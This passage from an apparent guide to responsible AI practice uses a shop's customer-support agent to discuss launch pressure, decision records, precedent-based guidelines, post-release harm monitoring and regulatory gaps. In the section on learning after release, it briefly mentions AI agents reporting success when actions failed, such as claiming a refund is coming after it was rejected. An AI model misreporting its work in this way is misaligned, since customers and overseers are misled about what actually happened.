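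Jain also said the company wants its model development to be safe inside the company as well as for users. Staff use is a kind of limited release, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats internal deployment as a separate stage with its own tests and monitoring.

OpenAI's rules also leave room for competitive pressure. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, the company says "we may adjust our requirements". Before doing so, it promises to confirm that the risks have really changed and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause. The shop is likely to hear a simpler version of the argument, that a competitor's bot already does the same thing. A manager may learn something about the market from that, but not how often the shop's own agent reveals an address.

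### How speed affects judgement

More than 120 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed mention that responsible AI work gets low priority, and these studies date from 2019 to 2025. In recent studies, dedicated responsible AI staff still say they are far outnumbered by the people building models and features. Start-ups struggle more than large technology companies because they are trying to survive and have no separate team for the work.

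**Deadlines** limit what people can find out, because practitioners often work to a timetable set by the product or model team that leaves time for only a superficial test. Leaders often resist further work that would cost money or delay a launch. Deadlines also affect which fix a team chooses. Ahlawat and colleagues heard about a company that introduced a list of blocked terms shortly before public demonstrations of an important product, and the list broke other systems. Product goals typically covered two weeks to three months, so a fix that needed longer could be left out of every plan. A condition on a release should therefore state what happens if it isn't met. "Improve identity checks after launch" will probably be put off, but "order lookups switch off on 15 January unless the new check is working" gives the product manager a reason to find an engineer.

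**Promotion criteria** give people a personal interest in the launch date. In the interviews by Smith and colleagues, a product manager who worried about untested AI features said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff." About 37% of survey respondents named a lack of incentives as an obstacle to using generative AI responsibly. The shop's 300 clean tests leave the number of disclosures very uncertain, and even an honest manager will find it natural to assume there are none if their bonus depends on launching before the holidays.

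**Unclear ownership** lets a problem pass between people who each have a good reason not to deal with it, as 15 of the 35 IBM developers described. At the shop, the agent's team can't fix an error in the order system, and the order system's team isn't launching anything that could be delayed. Somebody above both teams has to decide, which is a good reason to escalate early.

**Fear of being seen as an obstacle** is harder to observe because it makes people say less. Some of the ethics staff in *Minimum Viable Ethics* narrowed their requests in advance because they expected product teams to refuse. They had some reason to expect this, since product teams resented being told what was right for their own platform. Some also worried about how a project that helped only a small group would look in their performance review. So a director who hears no objections in a launch meeting can't assume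 that nobody has any.

Leaders can make it easier to raise concerns. One product manager told Smith and colleagues that when leaders make clear they expect care, everyone else feels free to say what worries them. At the shop, the director could ask each person for the best reason to delay before asking whether they support the launch. Everyone is then expected to give a reason, so the designer doesn't have to risk seeming difficult by offering one unasked.

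A few signs suggest that the organisation has already decided to launch on schedule, whatever the review finds. The reviewers have approved every product for a year, or none of the conditions set for the last three releases has been met. People raise concerns in private messages but not in the meeting. Sometimes they cite the launch date as a reason to accept a risk, although the date has no effect on how badly somebody could be hurt.

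### What product managers do anyway

People in product jobs seem able to take some action under these conditions. In the survey by Smith and colleagues, about 80% of the 303 respondents had adopted at least one of eight practices. The researchers divided the practices into actions one person can take with few resources and those that need training, tools or other teams.

| Practice | Respondents | Resources needed |
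|---|---|---|
| Protecting data privacy | 46.9% | Low |
| Taking responsible AI training | 42.6% | High |
| Asking about the data or model | 38.3% | Low |
| Documenting data or models, or otherwise making them transparent | 30.7% | Low |
| Using methods that explain a model's output | 30.4% | High |
| Testing for fairness or bias | 30.0% | High |
| Auditing generative AI tools | 25.4% | High |
| Adversarial testing | 14.2% | High |

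Smith and colleagues conclude that people prefer actions that take little effort and don't slow down the product. The 25 product managers they interviewed described checking whether an answer made sense and keeping private data out of other companies' models, neither of which required a senior manager's approval. The survey results broadly fit this, with average uptake of about 39% for the three low-resource practices and 29% for the other five. Training was the second most common practice, even though the researchers count it as high-resource because a company usually has to pay for it or organise it. Perhaps it is popular because, unlike an audit, it can't produce a result that delays a launch.

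In the workplaces studied, leadership commitment, written principles and a policy on generative AI were each associated with greater use of all eight practices. Clear incentives were associated with greater use of all the practices except privacy and transparency, which people can work on by themselves.

The strongest link was between having a policy and adversarial testing, with an odds ratio of 14.44. The paper describes this as making the practice up to 14 times more likely, but an odds ratio compares odds, not probabilities. Suppose 2% of people without a policy do adversarial testing. Their odds are 2 to 98, and multiplying these by 14.44 gives about 29 to 98, or a probability of 23%, which is about 11 times as likely. The gap between the odds ratio and the actual change in likelihood is larger for common practices. Written principles had an odds ratio of 7.06 for training, so if 20%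 of people took training without them, about 64% would with them, which is about three times as likely.

These associations are still strong, but they don't prove that writing a policy causes more testing. The same leaders may pay for both, and the same respondents reported both their company's conditions and their own behaviour. Google, which has its own interest in how companies govern AI, funded the research. It is still fairly safe to conclude that the shop's product manager can check tomorrow what data the agent sends to its supplier, but will need a director's support to get two weeks of adversarial testing.

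### Arguments that win support

People who need that support usually have to persuade someone whose main concern is the business. Practitioners in the studies Deng and colleagues reviewed named four arguments that might work. Here is how each argument could apply at the shop.

| Argument | What it could win | What it could leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Time to prevent disclosed addresses, because data protection law covers them | Customers trusting a polite wrong answer, which no rule clearly addresses |
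| Reputation and long-term profit | Staff to help after a disclosure that could reach the news | Harms that the victims never notice |
| Customer demand | Faster correction of wrong refunds | Couriers and others who buy nothing |
| Less effort | An automatic check on every reply | Slow work, such as talking to people who are still learning English |

Regulation seems to be the most effective way to change what product teams do, as Ahlawat and colleagues found. One interviewee said a single lawyer who calls something a legal requirement can "override any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement." New laws also lead companies to write down their procedures. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI published a governance framework that relates its safety practices to California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice.

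But a team that uses the law to make its case may end up working only on compliance. Some interviewees' teams had shifted to compliance and had too few resources left to work on explaining decisions or giving users more control. Where a law is vague, companies also help decide what it means. Ahlawat and colleagues cite the legal scholar Ari Waldman, who argues that courts and regulators have come to accept privacy paperwork as evidence of compliance even when it protects people poorly.

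Arguments about reputation work best during a crisis. When an election or a scandal made a problem urgent, ethics staff could change products quickly and with fewer objections. One engineer's emergency measure for sensitive content grew into a lasting project. The drawback is that somebody may already have been hurt by then. At some companies, staff knew before release about problems with generative AI that later dominated the news, but fixing them had not been a priority.

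There is less evidence that customer demand wins support for this work. Deng and colleagues mention two studies in which work on explaining AI decisions gained support once customers asked for it. Demand may help at companies whose customers know what to ask for, but someone whose address the agent has revealed to a stranger may not know it happened.

Making harm assessment easier meets the least resistance. Some ethics teams built fairness measures into the system that engineers already used to compare versions of a product, so the results appeared next to the business figures without extra work. One of them pointed out that including a measure is easier than getting people to act on it. The shop's automatic check would have the same limitation if nobody had the authority to switch off order lookups.

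### Do business arguments protect only profitable harms?

Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", after the minimum viable product, the simplest version a company can release. Ethics work survives when it prevents a legal problem, improves the product or ends a crisis. A product manager who worked on fairness said that if a problem poses no near-term legal risk and fixing it would clearly hurt the product, there is "virtually no way to get that work on the road today." An engineer who wanted to improve local civic content met resistance because too few people saw that content to affect the product's main targets.

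The same thing could happen at the shop to customers who get worse answers because of how they write. Those answers cost the shop only about $4,000 a month, so if a fix costs $10,000 a month, the business argument is for leaving these customers with worse service, even though the team ranked this harm second by severity.

Defenders of business arguments reasonably reply that ethics staff with little power often have no better option. A company may build a monitoring system to avoid fines and later use it to find harms that carry no fine. Practitioners also disagree about how much business and ethical goals differ. Many of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed sincerely believed that a product that works equally well for everyone is a better product, which is sometimes true.

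Still, the objection seems mostly correct. Business arguments can lead a company to do more work in total, but they also lead it to choose which harms to work on by cost. Deng and colleagues report that practitioners in many studies expected such arguments to produce superficial compliance more often than real change. Approved fixes are also at risk. If the team promises that better service for unusual spelling will increase sales, and sales stay flat, the next manager has a reason to remove the fix.

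The shop can use business arguments to get engineers and time without letting those arguments determine the order of work. The director could agree in advance to a few limits that apply whatever they cost, such as a maximum difference in wrong answers between groups of customers. She could also reserve some engineering time each month for harms that rank high by severity but low by cost to the shop. Both are easier to get before the shop sets a launch date.

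### What it costs to object

Persuading colleagues in this way is often hard on the people who do it. Deng and colleagues report burnout among practitioners who go beyond their official jobs to keep the work going, and frustration at never having the time to do it properly. Some people avoid responsible AI work and choose projects with more resources. Contractors and volunteers are in an even weaker position. One interviewee in *Minimum Viable Ethics* said a company laid off a senior full-time ethics employee while the interviewee continued some of the work unpaid.

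Several other interviewees lost their jobs shortly before or after they took part. The layoffs show that managers often considered this work dispensable, but not that anyone was punished for objecting, because technology companies were cutting staff generally at the time. Smith and colleagues point out that challenging the usual way of doing things can put someone's career or reputation at risk, which encourages people to leave the decision to somebody with more power. None of these studies measured how often objectors are passed over or dismissed.

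An employee at the shop can reduce the risk by raising a concern early, together with a colleague, and proposing a specific option. "Could we start with 5% of customers?" is easier for a busy manager to accept than "I don't think this is safe." If the manager refuses, the employee can ask who is accepting the risk and request a short written answer. That sometimes changes the decision, because people tend to reconsider when their name will be on it.

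When internal routes fail, a person can go outside the company. Deng and colleagues mention two studies from 2024 that recommend accessible external channels, but they consider it an open question how charities, journalists or other organisations could support the people who use them. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends the Union's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act, and California's law on frontier AI protects certain safety staff at the largest developers. An employee who knows that the shop has concealed a disclosure of addresses could also contact the data protection authority.

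Whistleblower protection depends on the country, the channel and the content of the report, so it is wise to talk to an independent lawyer or a trade union before reporting, and not to take customer data as proof. The protection tends to cover breaches of the law, and a designer who believes that the bot's apologies lead people to trust wrong answers may have no breach to report. If her manager has heard the argument and decided to launch anyway, she can keep collecting examples, ask for another review after the release or look for a different job.

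## Recording decisions and turning them into guidance

Suppose the shop decides whether its support agent may apologise when a customer corrects it, but the only record is a closed ticket that reads "Apology wording approved". Four months later, another team building a bot for the returns page has the same question. The designer who tested the wording has left, so the new team has to search the rules and ask customers again. It may well reach a different answer, because different people are deciding and nobody knows which facts the first decision was based on.

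Someone could also read "approved" as permission for every bot. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) describes this as a general problem. Organisations usually keep a decision's inputs and outcome, but they less often record which rule somebody applied, to what, and with what limits.

Automatic logs rarely record the reasons for a decision. They may show that the agent said "sorry", but not why the shop allowed it. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems, and 87% said their organisation automatically recorded information about its system, mostly usage, customer and performance data. One practitioner in *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (2025) wanted to capture only system events and data flow, to fix performance problems and spot leaks.

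### What to write down

Brandes proposes testing whether a decision record is true and whether a reader with only the record and the items it cites could explain the decision, know its limits, work through it again and challenge it. Brandes derives ten questions from these uses by asking what a reader could no longer do if the record lacked one of the answers.

The record below answers most of the ten, including how long the decision holds and what would reopen the case. The entries are invented.

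| Field | Entry for the support agent |
|---|---|
| Question | May the agent apologise when a customer corrects it about a refund? |
| Rules searched | The AI Act's transparency rules, consumer law (with the lawyer), company policy, the style guide, earlier decisions |
| Gap found | Policy says "helpful and honest". Two designers applied it and disagreed, so it is too abstract |
| Evidence | Ten customers read three sample replies. Two, both still learning English, took "sorry" as a promise to pay |
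| Decision and reason | The agent says "I got that wrong", gives the correct answer and links to the returns policy. It leaves out "sorry" because some readers would expect money |
| Dissent | One designer thinks any admission of error makes the agent seem more like a person, so customers will trust it too much |
| Decider and date | Head of customer support, who owns the policy, 1 December 2026 |
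| Conditions | The user researcher repeats the test in Spanish by 31 January. Until then, Spanish replies give only the correct answer |
| Not settled | Whether other bots may apologise, and whether the agent is safe to release |
| Expiry | 1 June 2027. If nobody has reviewed the decision by then, the agent gives only the correct answer |
| Reopen if | The supplier changes the model, the agent gets a new tool, or a customer takes a reply as a promise |
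| Where to object | The customer support policy inbox, open to staff and customers |

Ten readers are too few to show how common the misunderstanding is, but they show that it happens. The designer's dissent is worth keeping on record even though it was overruled. If customers later believe the agent too readily, the shop will know who predicted it and can ask them.

Many software teams already keep architecture decision records, short documents that describe the context, status and consequences of a design choice. According to Brandes, these records have no fields for who had the authority to decide, what the decision leaves open or how to challenge it. A company whose engineers use them could add those fields instead of starting a new system.

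The decider should complete the record on the same day, because readers can't tell whether a late record gives the original reasons or an excuse made up afterward. Brandes's software flags any record created more than 24 hours after the decision. It can also find empty fields and contradictory dates, but it can't check whether a record is true. To find out whether the ten customers read the replies, for example, someone has to look at the researcher's notes.

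Nobody has shown that such records lead to better decisions. Brandes wrote both the software and the invented records used to test it. The only real records in the study are 25 statements by online platforms about why they had restricted content or accounts. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule, or 24 on a stricter reading. A language model coded the statements and Brandes checked the coding. The sample is small, but it suggests that people can complete a compulsory form without giving their reasons.

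### More records, of uneven quality

Documentation has become more routine. In studies from 2018 to 2022, Deng and colleagues often found no documentation of responsible AI work, or only piecemeal notes on data with little connection to fairness or transparency. In more recent studies, designated staff document everything from a project's goals to its behaviour after release. In two of these studies, good documentation of continuous model evaluation counted towards some practitioners' key performance indicators, the targets by which an employer judges their work. This gives those practitioners a reason to spend time on documentation, though two studies are too few to show how common the practice is.

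Standards still differ between teams, it is often unclear who is responsible, and models change faster than people can update the documents. Some interviewees in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) kept fairness requirements on a shared Confluence page, in Jira tickets or in logs, and many reported having no official documentation.

Targets can also make records worse. In the survey by Chappidi and colleagues, 58 of 100 respondents said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those thought the change was positive. But 23 said employees had tried to resist or evade it. One described people changing information en masse to fit their performance targets, then reversing the changes after the audit. A version history would make this easier to catch. Rewarding people for the number of fields they complete would mostly encourage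 them to fill in boxes. If the shop wants to reward good records, it could occasionally check whether a colleague who wasn't involved can use a record to explain the decision and apply it.

### From one case to a guideline

Product teams can use past decisions as precedents, much as lawyers in many countries use past judgments. In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2023) compared this approach with written guidelines. Thirty-five members of three Reddit communities decided whether to keep or remove comments, and 60 people from two demographic groups rated how toxic posts were. Participants used written guidelines for some decisions; for others, they saw similar past cases and marked each as "precedent" or "doesn't apply".

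When the chosen precedents determined the result, decisions matched the group's correct answers significantly more often in four of the five groups, by 16 to 23 percentage points. No group improved significantly when participants looked at the precedents and then decided freely.

If the same is true of product teams, a folder of old decisions that people only glance at will change very little. The shop could instead require teams to follow a matching decision unless they record a relevant difference between the cases. The comparison with Reddit is limited, because a community has thousands of similar comments and the shop may have only three bots. Binding precedents also lead later teams to repeat a mistake if the first decision was wrong.

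To use the apology decision as a precedent, the shop first has to state which facts mattered. The replies concerned money the shop might owe, some customers read "sorry" as a promise to pay, and customers could check the answer through a link. The colour of the chat window and the name of the bot didn't matter. The team can then compare each new product with those facts:

| New product | What differs | Does the decision apply? |
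|---|---|---|
| Bot on the returns page | None of the facts that mattered | Yes |
| Shoe recommender | The shop owes nobody money, so "sorry" can hardly sound like a promise to pay | No, and the team can consider an apology afresh |
| Telephone version of the agent | Customers hear the answer and can't follow a link | In part, so the team tests spoken replies first |

After a few similar cases, writing a guideline saves the team time. A first draft might read, "When a customer corrects a bot about money, the bot says it was wrong, gives the correct answer and links to the policy, without saying 'sorry'." The team should test the draft on hard cases before anyone relies on it.

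Suppose the customer is mistaken when they say the bot made an error. Under the draft, the bot would admit to the error anyway and might offer a refund the customer isn't owed. The guideline therefore needs a step where the bot checks the order and the policy before it agrees. Or suppose a customer mentions that the late parcel contained clothes for a funeral. Most colleagues would probably want the bot to say it is sorry for the customer's loss, which the draft forbids.

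*PolicyCraft* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a system for this kind of work. Users discuss and vote on specific cases regardless of the current rule, then revise the rule. This separates two kinds of disagreement. If everyone agrees about the funeral but applying the draft leads to a different answer, the wording is wrong. If colleagues disagree about the funeral itself, rewording won't help, and whoever owns the guideline has to decide.

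The researchers tried the system in two university courses where students were writing rules on using generative AI. Students who worked from cases reached greater consensus and supported their rules more strongly than students whose system didn't help with cases. However, the students were writing rules for themselves. The shop's guidelines also affect customers and couriers, who have no vote, so agreement among staff is weaker evidence that a guideline is fair.

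Cases can also help when people disagree about principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes an argument that people who can't agree on a general principle, or on what it means, can often still agree on a particular case. The shop's two designers might never settle whether software can be honest about being sorry, yet both accept "I got that wrong". If the team runs out of hard cases, a language model can suggest more. *Botender* (2025), for example, generates cases to help online communities find disagreements about how their bot should behave.

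The finished guideline needs a named owner who answers questions, approves exceptions and keeps the original cases attached. Without the cases, someone who later reads, for example, a ban on the word "sorry" has to guess the reason for it.

### When the facts or the model have changed

Teams can easily copy a guideline to a product where the facts differ. Suppose the shop adds a bot that explains why a customer can't pay in instalments, and its team borrows the phrase "I got that wrong". A customer may think the refusal was a mistake and order something they can't afford. The link to the returns policy doesn't help, because the policy contains nothing about the customer's own credit data. A typical warning sign is a record in which the product's name has changed but the evidence is the same.

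A rule can also stop working after the model changes, even if the product looks the same. The shop banned "sorry" because some customers took it as a promise. Suppose the supplier updates the model and the agent starts writing "We'll make this right" instead. That follows the rule but sounds even more like a promise to pay. Conversely, a team can keep an awkward restriction for years after the fault behind it has gone.

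The best protection is to keep the hard cases and sample replies as a test and rerun it after every update. The record should name the model version, and the shop should ask its supplier to announce changes, since the team may otherwise not know about an update. Recital 71 of the AI Act, quoted in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), calls for this kind of upkeep for high-risk systems, with technical documentation kept up to date throughout a system's lifetime.

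Failed safeguards are also worth recording. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) points out that if nobody notes why a team built a safeguard and later removed it, an investigator has to rediscover the reasons.

### Learning after release

Some harms will appear only when customers use the agent. The shop can track these in an internal database of user reports and model failures, like those in four recent studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed. Each entry could include what happened, who was affected, the model version, the decision record that covered the situation, and what the team changed. With the link to the decision record, the owner can see that the case may need reopening. Near misses, such as a wrong refund that staff caught in time, belong in the database too.

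An agent's final reply is seldom enough to explain an incident. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* warns that a company may log enough to satisfy the AI Act and still be unable to tell which search, tool call or model step determined a disputed decision. For nearly all the high-risk uses it lists, the Act sets no minimum content for logs. The shop should therefore log the help page the agent found, the tools it used and what the order system returned, and strictly limit access to these logs because they contain customer data.

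Internal reports come only from people who contact the shop. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, looked for harms in what people write on Reddit. Their method had four main steps:

1. They selected the 1,000 Reddit communities with the highest share of posts about AI harms, and collected 5.7 million posts from January 2025 to June 2026.
2. A language model picked out about 575,000 posts that described a harm or serious worry, and summarised each one.
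3. The model extracted short descriptions of the problems, merged similar ones and organised the most common into 12 categories with 47 subcategories. It did not start from any existing taxonomy.
4. It assigned the posts to these categories, so that the researchers could follow each one over time.

General frustration was the largest category, with 45% of the posts, followed by false or inaccurate output (16%) and psychological distress (14%). A post could belong to several categories. Worries about the privacy and security of AI agents rose steeply in early 2026. Complaints about exaggerated claims for AI grew steadily and often came from employees whose managers had imposed it too early. Posts by people grieving for an AI companion jumped in August 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a popular model, and again in February 2026, when it retired the model for good after briefly restoring it.

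The researchers compared their categories with the 24 in an expert taxonomy, the MIT AI Risk Repository. Their categories fully covered 13 of these, partly covered eight and missed three, including concentration of power. The researchers also found harms that the taxonomy lacked, such as grief over lost companions.

In a check of 100 posts, 30% of those the model had selected were not about AI harm. The reported recall (the share of relevant posts that the model found) was 97%. This is probably too high, because the check used equal numbers of selected and rejected posts, although the model had rejected about nine times as many as it selected. The published figures imply that one of the 50 rejected posts was relevant. If that rate is typical, the model missed about 100,000 relevant posts and its recall was nearer 80%. This estimate rests on one post, so the real figure could be much higher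 or lower.

Rowe and colleagues argue that their method can reveal a problem within days, whereas incident databases depend on news coverage or formal reports. The spikes in grief follow the model changes closely. But the researchers built their categories from all 18 months of posts, so they knew what to look for when they examined August 2025. A team watching at the time would first have had to recognise a new kind of complaint. Reddit's users are also disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. Over 70% of the posts were about harm to the writer, so the method would probably miss harm to someone else, such as a courier whom the shop's agent had blamed for a late parcel.

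Few people will discuss one shop's agent on Reddit, but the shop could apply the same steps to its support messages and reviews. It can also use the finding that many posts described agents reporting success when an action had failed. The shop's agent might tell a customer that a refund is on its way after the order system has rejected it. This harm is not on the team's list, so the team can add it and compare the agent's refund messages with the payment records.

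### What outsiders need to know

Most of these records stay inside the company, so regulators and campaigners depend on what it publishes. *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?* (Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova, 2024) is a study of whether companies' documents help such people, based on hour-long sessions with 19 of them between July and October 2023. Thirteen worked in civil society organisations and six in law or regulation, and 16 of the 19 were in the United States. Participants imagined a "magic paper" that would answer any question about an AI system, examined a real document, such as one of Google's model cards, and discussed ways to hold companies to account.

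They thought the documents were valuable but had four main concerns. The documents put the people affected by a system second, for example by reporting accuracy when the worry was surveillance. As one researcher put it, "A more accurate Big Brother isn't safer or better." Companies could publish documents for their most presentable models and leave out the risky ones. Disclosure often had no consequences and could even make a harmful product seem acceptable. Finally, some documents seemed to shift responsibility to whoever used the system.

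Participants wanted something close to a decision record. They asked who had framed the problem, who took part in development, what the company rewarded and which policy choices lay behind technical ones. A model card that lists only test scores leaves out all of this information. One person also wanted to see every rule behind Instagram's feed because they suspected that Meta had chosen a harmless example.

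Fear of liability can discourage companies from keeping detailed records. Participants told Kawakami and colleagues that legal departments worry about liability if a company appears to have known about a harm. In the shop's case, a customer who lost money could point to the record of two readers misunderstanding "sorry", but the same record shows that the shop looked for the problem and changed the wording. Which matters more in court depends on the country and the case, so the shop should ask its lawyer before an incident.

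Trade secrets and security are also legitimate concerns. Competitors could use a detailed description of a product to copy it, and an impostor could use an account of the agent's identity checks to get past them. These risks justify leaving out particular details, but not withholding the whole record. The shop could publish the question, the decision, the known harms, the decision-maker's job title and how to object, while keeping security settings and customer data private. Keeping no written record would spare the shop some awkward questions, but it would also leave its own staff without the information.

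Participants also suggested safe ways for companies to show civil society groups unfinished systems while there is still time to change them. This would help with the selection problem, because a company would no longer have to choose between publishing an embarrassing document and hiding it, though it would still need to act on what it heard. Deng and colleagues similarly recommend that regulators require companies to justify their trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they found, instead of asking for more reports.

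The study records what people thought of these documents, but it can't show whether the documents reduced harm. All three researchers did the work at Microsoft, whose documents were among the examples. Some people they contacted refused to take part in research funded by a technology company, so the sample may leave out the strongest critics.

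## Who is left to fill the gaps

The shop's agent gives worse answers to people who write in unusual ways, and nobody has decided how large a difference is acceptable. People at four levels could make that decision.

| Level | What people there can do | What they know | What they have settled about the worse answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Bind every company and penalise those that disobey | Harms across many companies, but little about one product | Equality law may protect a customer with dyslexia, but it sets no acceptable error rate for a chatbot |
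| Industry standards | Agree on tests and methods that companies can share | Technical practice at the organisations that take part | No agreed test covers refund questions with unusual spelling |
| Company | Set thresholds, budgets and launch dates | Costs, complaints and contracts with suppliers | Bots must be "helpful and honest" |
| Individual worker | Run a test, change the wording or raise a concern | How this agent behaves and how some customers react | Whatever the engineer chooses before Monday's launch |

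If legislators set no limit and no standards body has written a test, the shop's director has to rely on company policy. If the policy is vague, the engineer has to pick a limit. If she picks none and the agent goes live, she has still made a decision, perhaps without noticing. She has the least authority of anyone involved, since she can't bind other companies or move the launch date. She knows this agent better than any legislator does, but she hasn't seen the complaints at other shops, the lawyer's advice or the supplier's training data.

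Responsibility can also get lost between companies. Deng and colleagues describe how the developers of a large model may not see how customers use it, while the companies that build products on it may not see the design decisions behind it. They cite Cobbe and others (2023), who called this an "accountability horizon". The shop's engineer might suspect that the worse answers come from the supplier's training data but have no way to check.

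There are three common explanations for these gaps, and each implies a different remedy.

### Rules that are too general

If the rules are too general, somebody should write more specific ones. The main evidence that they are too general is that most of the studies Deng and colleagues reviewed found the available help too abstract for daily work.

Some practitioners themselves want binding rules. Malone-Gawu interviewed nine, who said that each team or company chose its own definition of fairness. They had to justify fairness work to colleagues focused on deadlines and budgets, and good intentions weakened as a project went on. Several wanted common benchmarks like those in the EU's AI Act, and many saw such rules as a safeguard rather than a limitation.

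Workers have reason to ask for more rules, because a binding rule moves the decision back up to someone with more authority. If the law set a maximum difference in wrong answers, the shop's engineer wouldn't have to persuade her manager that the problem matters, and the manager wouldn't have to worry that competitors were saving money by ignoring it. Nine interviews can't show how many practitioners agree, and people who volunteer to talk about AI bias probably want rules more than their colleagues do.

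This explanation doesn't fit industries that already have rules very well. Deng and colleagues found a small number of studies of finance, human resources and healthcare, where privacy and anti-discrimination laws applied. Organisations in these industries often formally required fairness testing, but they rarely supported it systematically or assigned people who knew how to do it. A more detailed law would still need someone with the time and skill to carry it out, although people who favour specific rules would be partly right to reply that the existing laws don't explain how to test a model.

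More specific rules can also make people think less. Deng and colleagues warn of "symbolic compliance", in which a company creates the committees and documents a regulator expects without changing what it builds. They cite Edelman's research on US anti-discrimination laws, after which human resources departments grew but compliance structures could become detached from real reform. At the shop, a rule that every bot must pass a fairness test could lead the team to run the cheapest test and stop asking who gets bad answers.

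People who want better rules answer that this is a reason to write them differently. Deng and colleagues recommend tying each requirement to a particular stage of development and making rules easy to revise. The AI Act, for example, has annexes that can change without a new law. These changes would help with outdated rules but less with symbolic compliance, because a company can write a justification as mechanically as it ticks a box.

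### Harm that depends on context

A second explanation is that no rule can anticipate what will hurt people in a particular setting, so companies should invest in judgement, time and consultation. Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) argue this in detail in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they interviewed 14 people who design, study or govern AI systems meant to combat human trafficking. The participants included developers, researchers, police, commercial staff and people from civil society. The systems ranged from tools that search for hidden victims to a chatbot that offers victims help.

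The setting is useful because almost everyone in it wants to reduce exploitation, so indifference is a less likely explanation for ignored harms than it would be in an ordinary company. People still disagreed about what was responsible. The developer of the support chatbot assumed that an abuser might be looking over the user's shoulder, so the bot has no accounts, doesn't collect IP addresses, resets after two hours of inactivity and has a button for leaving quickly. An investigator who worked with data from the dark web saw the same kind of traceable information as a way to find victims. A single rule about how much data to collect would have worked badly for one of them.

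Do-Ngoc and Carmel traced how a concern can get lost at four points:

| Point | How the concern gets lost | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | People don't recognise it as a problem | Asked whether demographic indicators could lead to racial profiling, an investigator replied, "I don't know how much more to add to that, sorry" |
| Judgement | People recognise it but rank something else higher | Someone who worked on supply-chain software said, "we still need to drive revenue first" |
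| Action | People want to act but can't, or leave it to others | A researcher wanted to work alongside the future users of a tool, but had no money, contacts or mandate to do so |
| Building it in | The concern influences the design but doesn't last | Some tools were discontinued after staff left |

Some participants did turn a concern into a design decision. One team building a screening tool for workers considered collecting photographs to tell apart people with similar names. Frontline staff supported the idea, but the team decided that photographs would put workers at too much risk and left them out. A checklist might have prompted the question, but the team would still have had to weigh mistaken identity against exposure for these particular workers. Do-Ngoc and Carmel conclude that a guideline or checklist alone may be "too rigid" for such decisions.

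They identify three conditions that helped people act on a concern. People needed time, which the screening tool's developer called a "luxury" of working at a research institute. It also helped to have worked in more than one field or have regular contact with the people affected. Finally, people needed a mandate and an organisation that would keep the work going. One researcher could refuse to share data on victims with the police because the researcher's unit was officially responsible for protecting victims.

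Do-Ngoc and Carmel recommend lasting arrangements, with dedicated funding, that let affected people and specialists question a team's data and assumptions and change its decisions. At the shop, this could mean paying the same group of language learners to try the agent every few months, and letting the user researcher delay a release if the learners can't understand it.

The study is limited because the researchers found 11 of the 14 participants through professional contacts or referrals, did not watch anyone at work, and did not interview survivors. They also can't show that teams with more time and consultation harm fewer people. Some of their interpretations are uncertain. For example, the investigator's short answer about profiling may show a blind spot, as they suggest, but it could also have been caution about a sensitive subject.

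Context does not explain everything in the interviews, either. The supply-chain participant understood that workers might suffer and said that most companies "don't care about it" unless investors press them. More consultation would hardly have changed that. The researcher who protected victims' data used good judgement, which had an effect because a rule about the unit's role gave it authority.

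In practice, a company can also say "it depends on the context" to avoid commitments it would rather not make. Do-Ngoc and Carmel's answer is for teams to document their reasoning, including the trade-offs, the alternatives they rejected and the data they chose not to collect, so that others can challenge the decision. This works only if someone outside the team can see the record and require a reply.

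The study also contains an example of compliance taking the place of thought. The dark-web investigator said, "I only care about GDPR as I protect the data that I have", referring to the EU's data protection law. Beyond that, the investigator thought people who exploit others had no right to privacy. The law gave the investigator a duty to keep data secure, but it doesn't seem to have prompted them to ask whether to collect the data at all. People seem to treat a rule they know as the whole of their responsibility, though the law can't be blamed for everything they overlook.

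### Firms that gain from leaving matters open

A less charitable explanation is that vague rules suit companies. Fixing the worse answers would cost the shop more than leaving them, so until someone sets a limit, the shop saves money while its customers are harmed. If this is why the gap exists, someone outside the company has to make ignoring the harm more expensive for it than fixing the problem.

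The low priority of responsible AI work in most studies fits this explanation, although ordinary time pressure could also cause it. In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) add an argument about language. They point out that companies design their lists of AI risks partly to meet their own needs, such as setting priorities and conforming to regulation. When people treat risk as a property of the model, they leave it to the laboratories and their technical experts, and pay less attention to rights and remedies. This opinion essay gives a plausible account of whom the vocabulary benefits, but it doesn't establish that companies chose those terms for that reason.

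Companies' actions after someone gets hurt are better evidence. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed all 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of March 2025, with 4,743 reports, mostly from news media. In 2023, the database's editors had begun tagging reports that contained a response from whoever built or used the system. Only 48 incidents had any tagged reports. Of the 163 tagged reports, five met the editors' definition of an official public response. The rest mostly recorded comments that journalists had obtained from a spokesperson, or other people's reactions. Even the official responses promised improvement without explaining what the company had learned.

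Someone was more likely to answer in these situations:

- **A law applied.** In seven incidents with responses, a company had harmed users of a system it had both built and deployed. In three of them, authorities held it to account, including under existing trading and data laws. The other responses were mostly slight.
- **A court got involved.** Police in Detroit changed how they used facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit.
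- **The victim was an organisation.** After its chatbot Tay posted racist messages to users, Microsoft published a blog post. When Microsoft harmed another organisation, it opened an official investigation within a month.
- **The public was outraged.** In New Jersey, fake nude images of pupils circulated at a high school. Parents organised, the police investigated and legislators proposed new laws, though nobody had identified who made the images.

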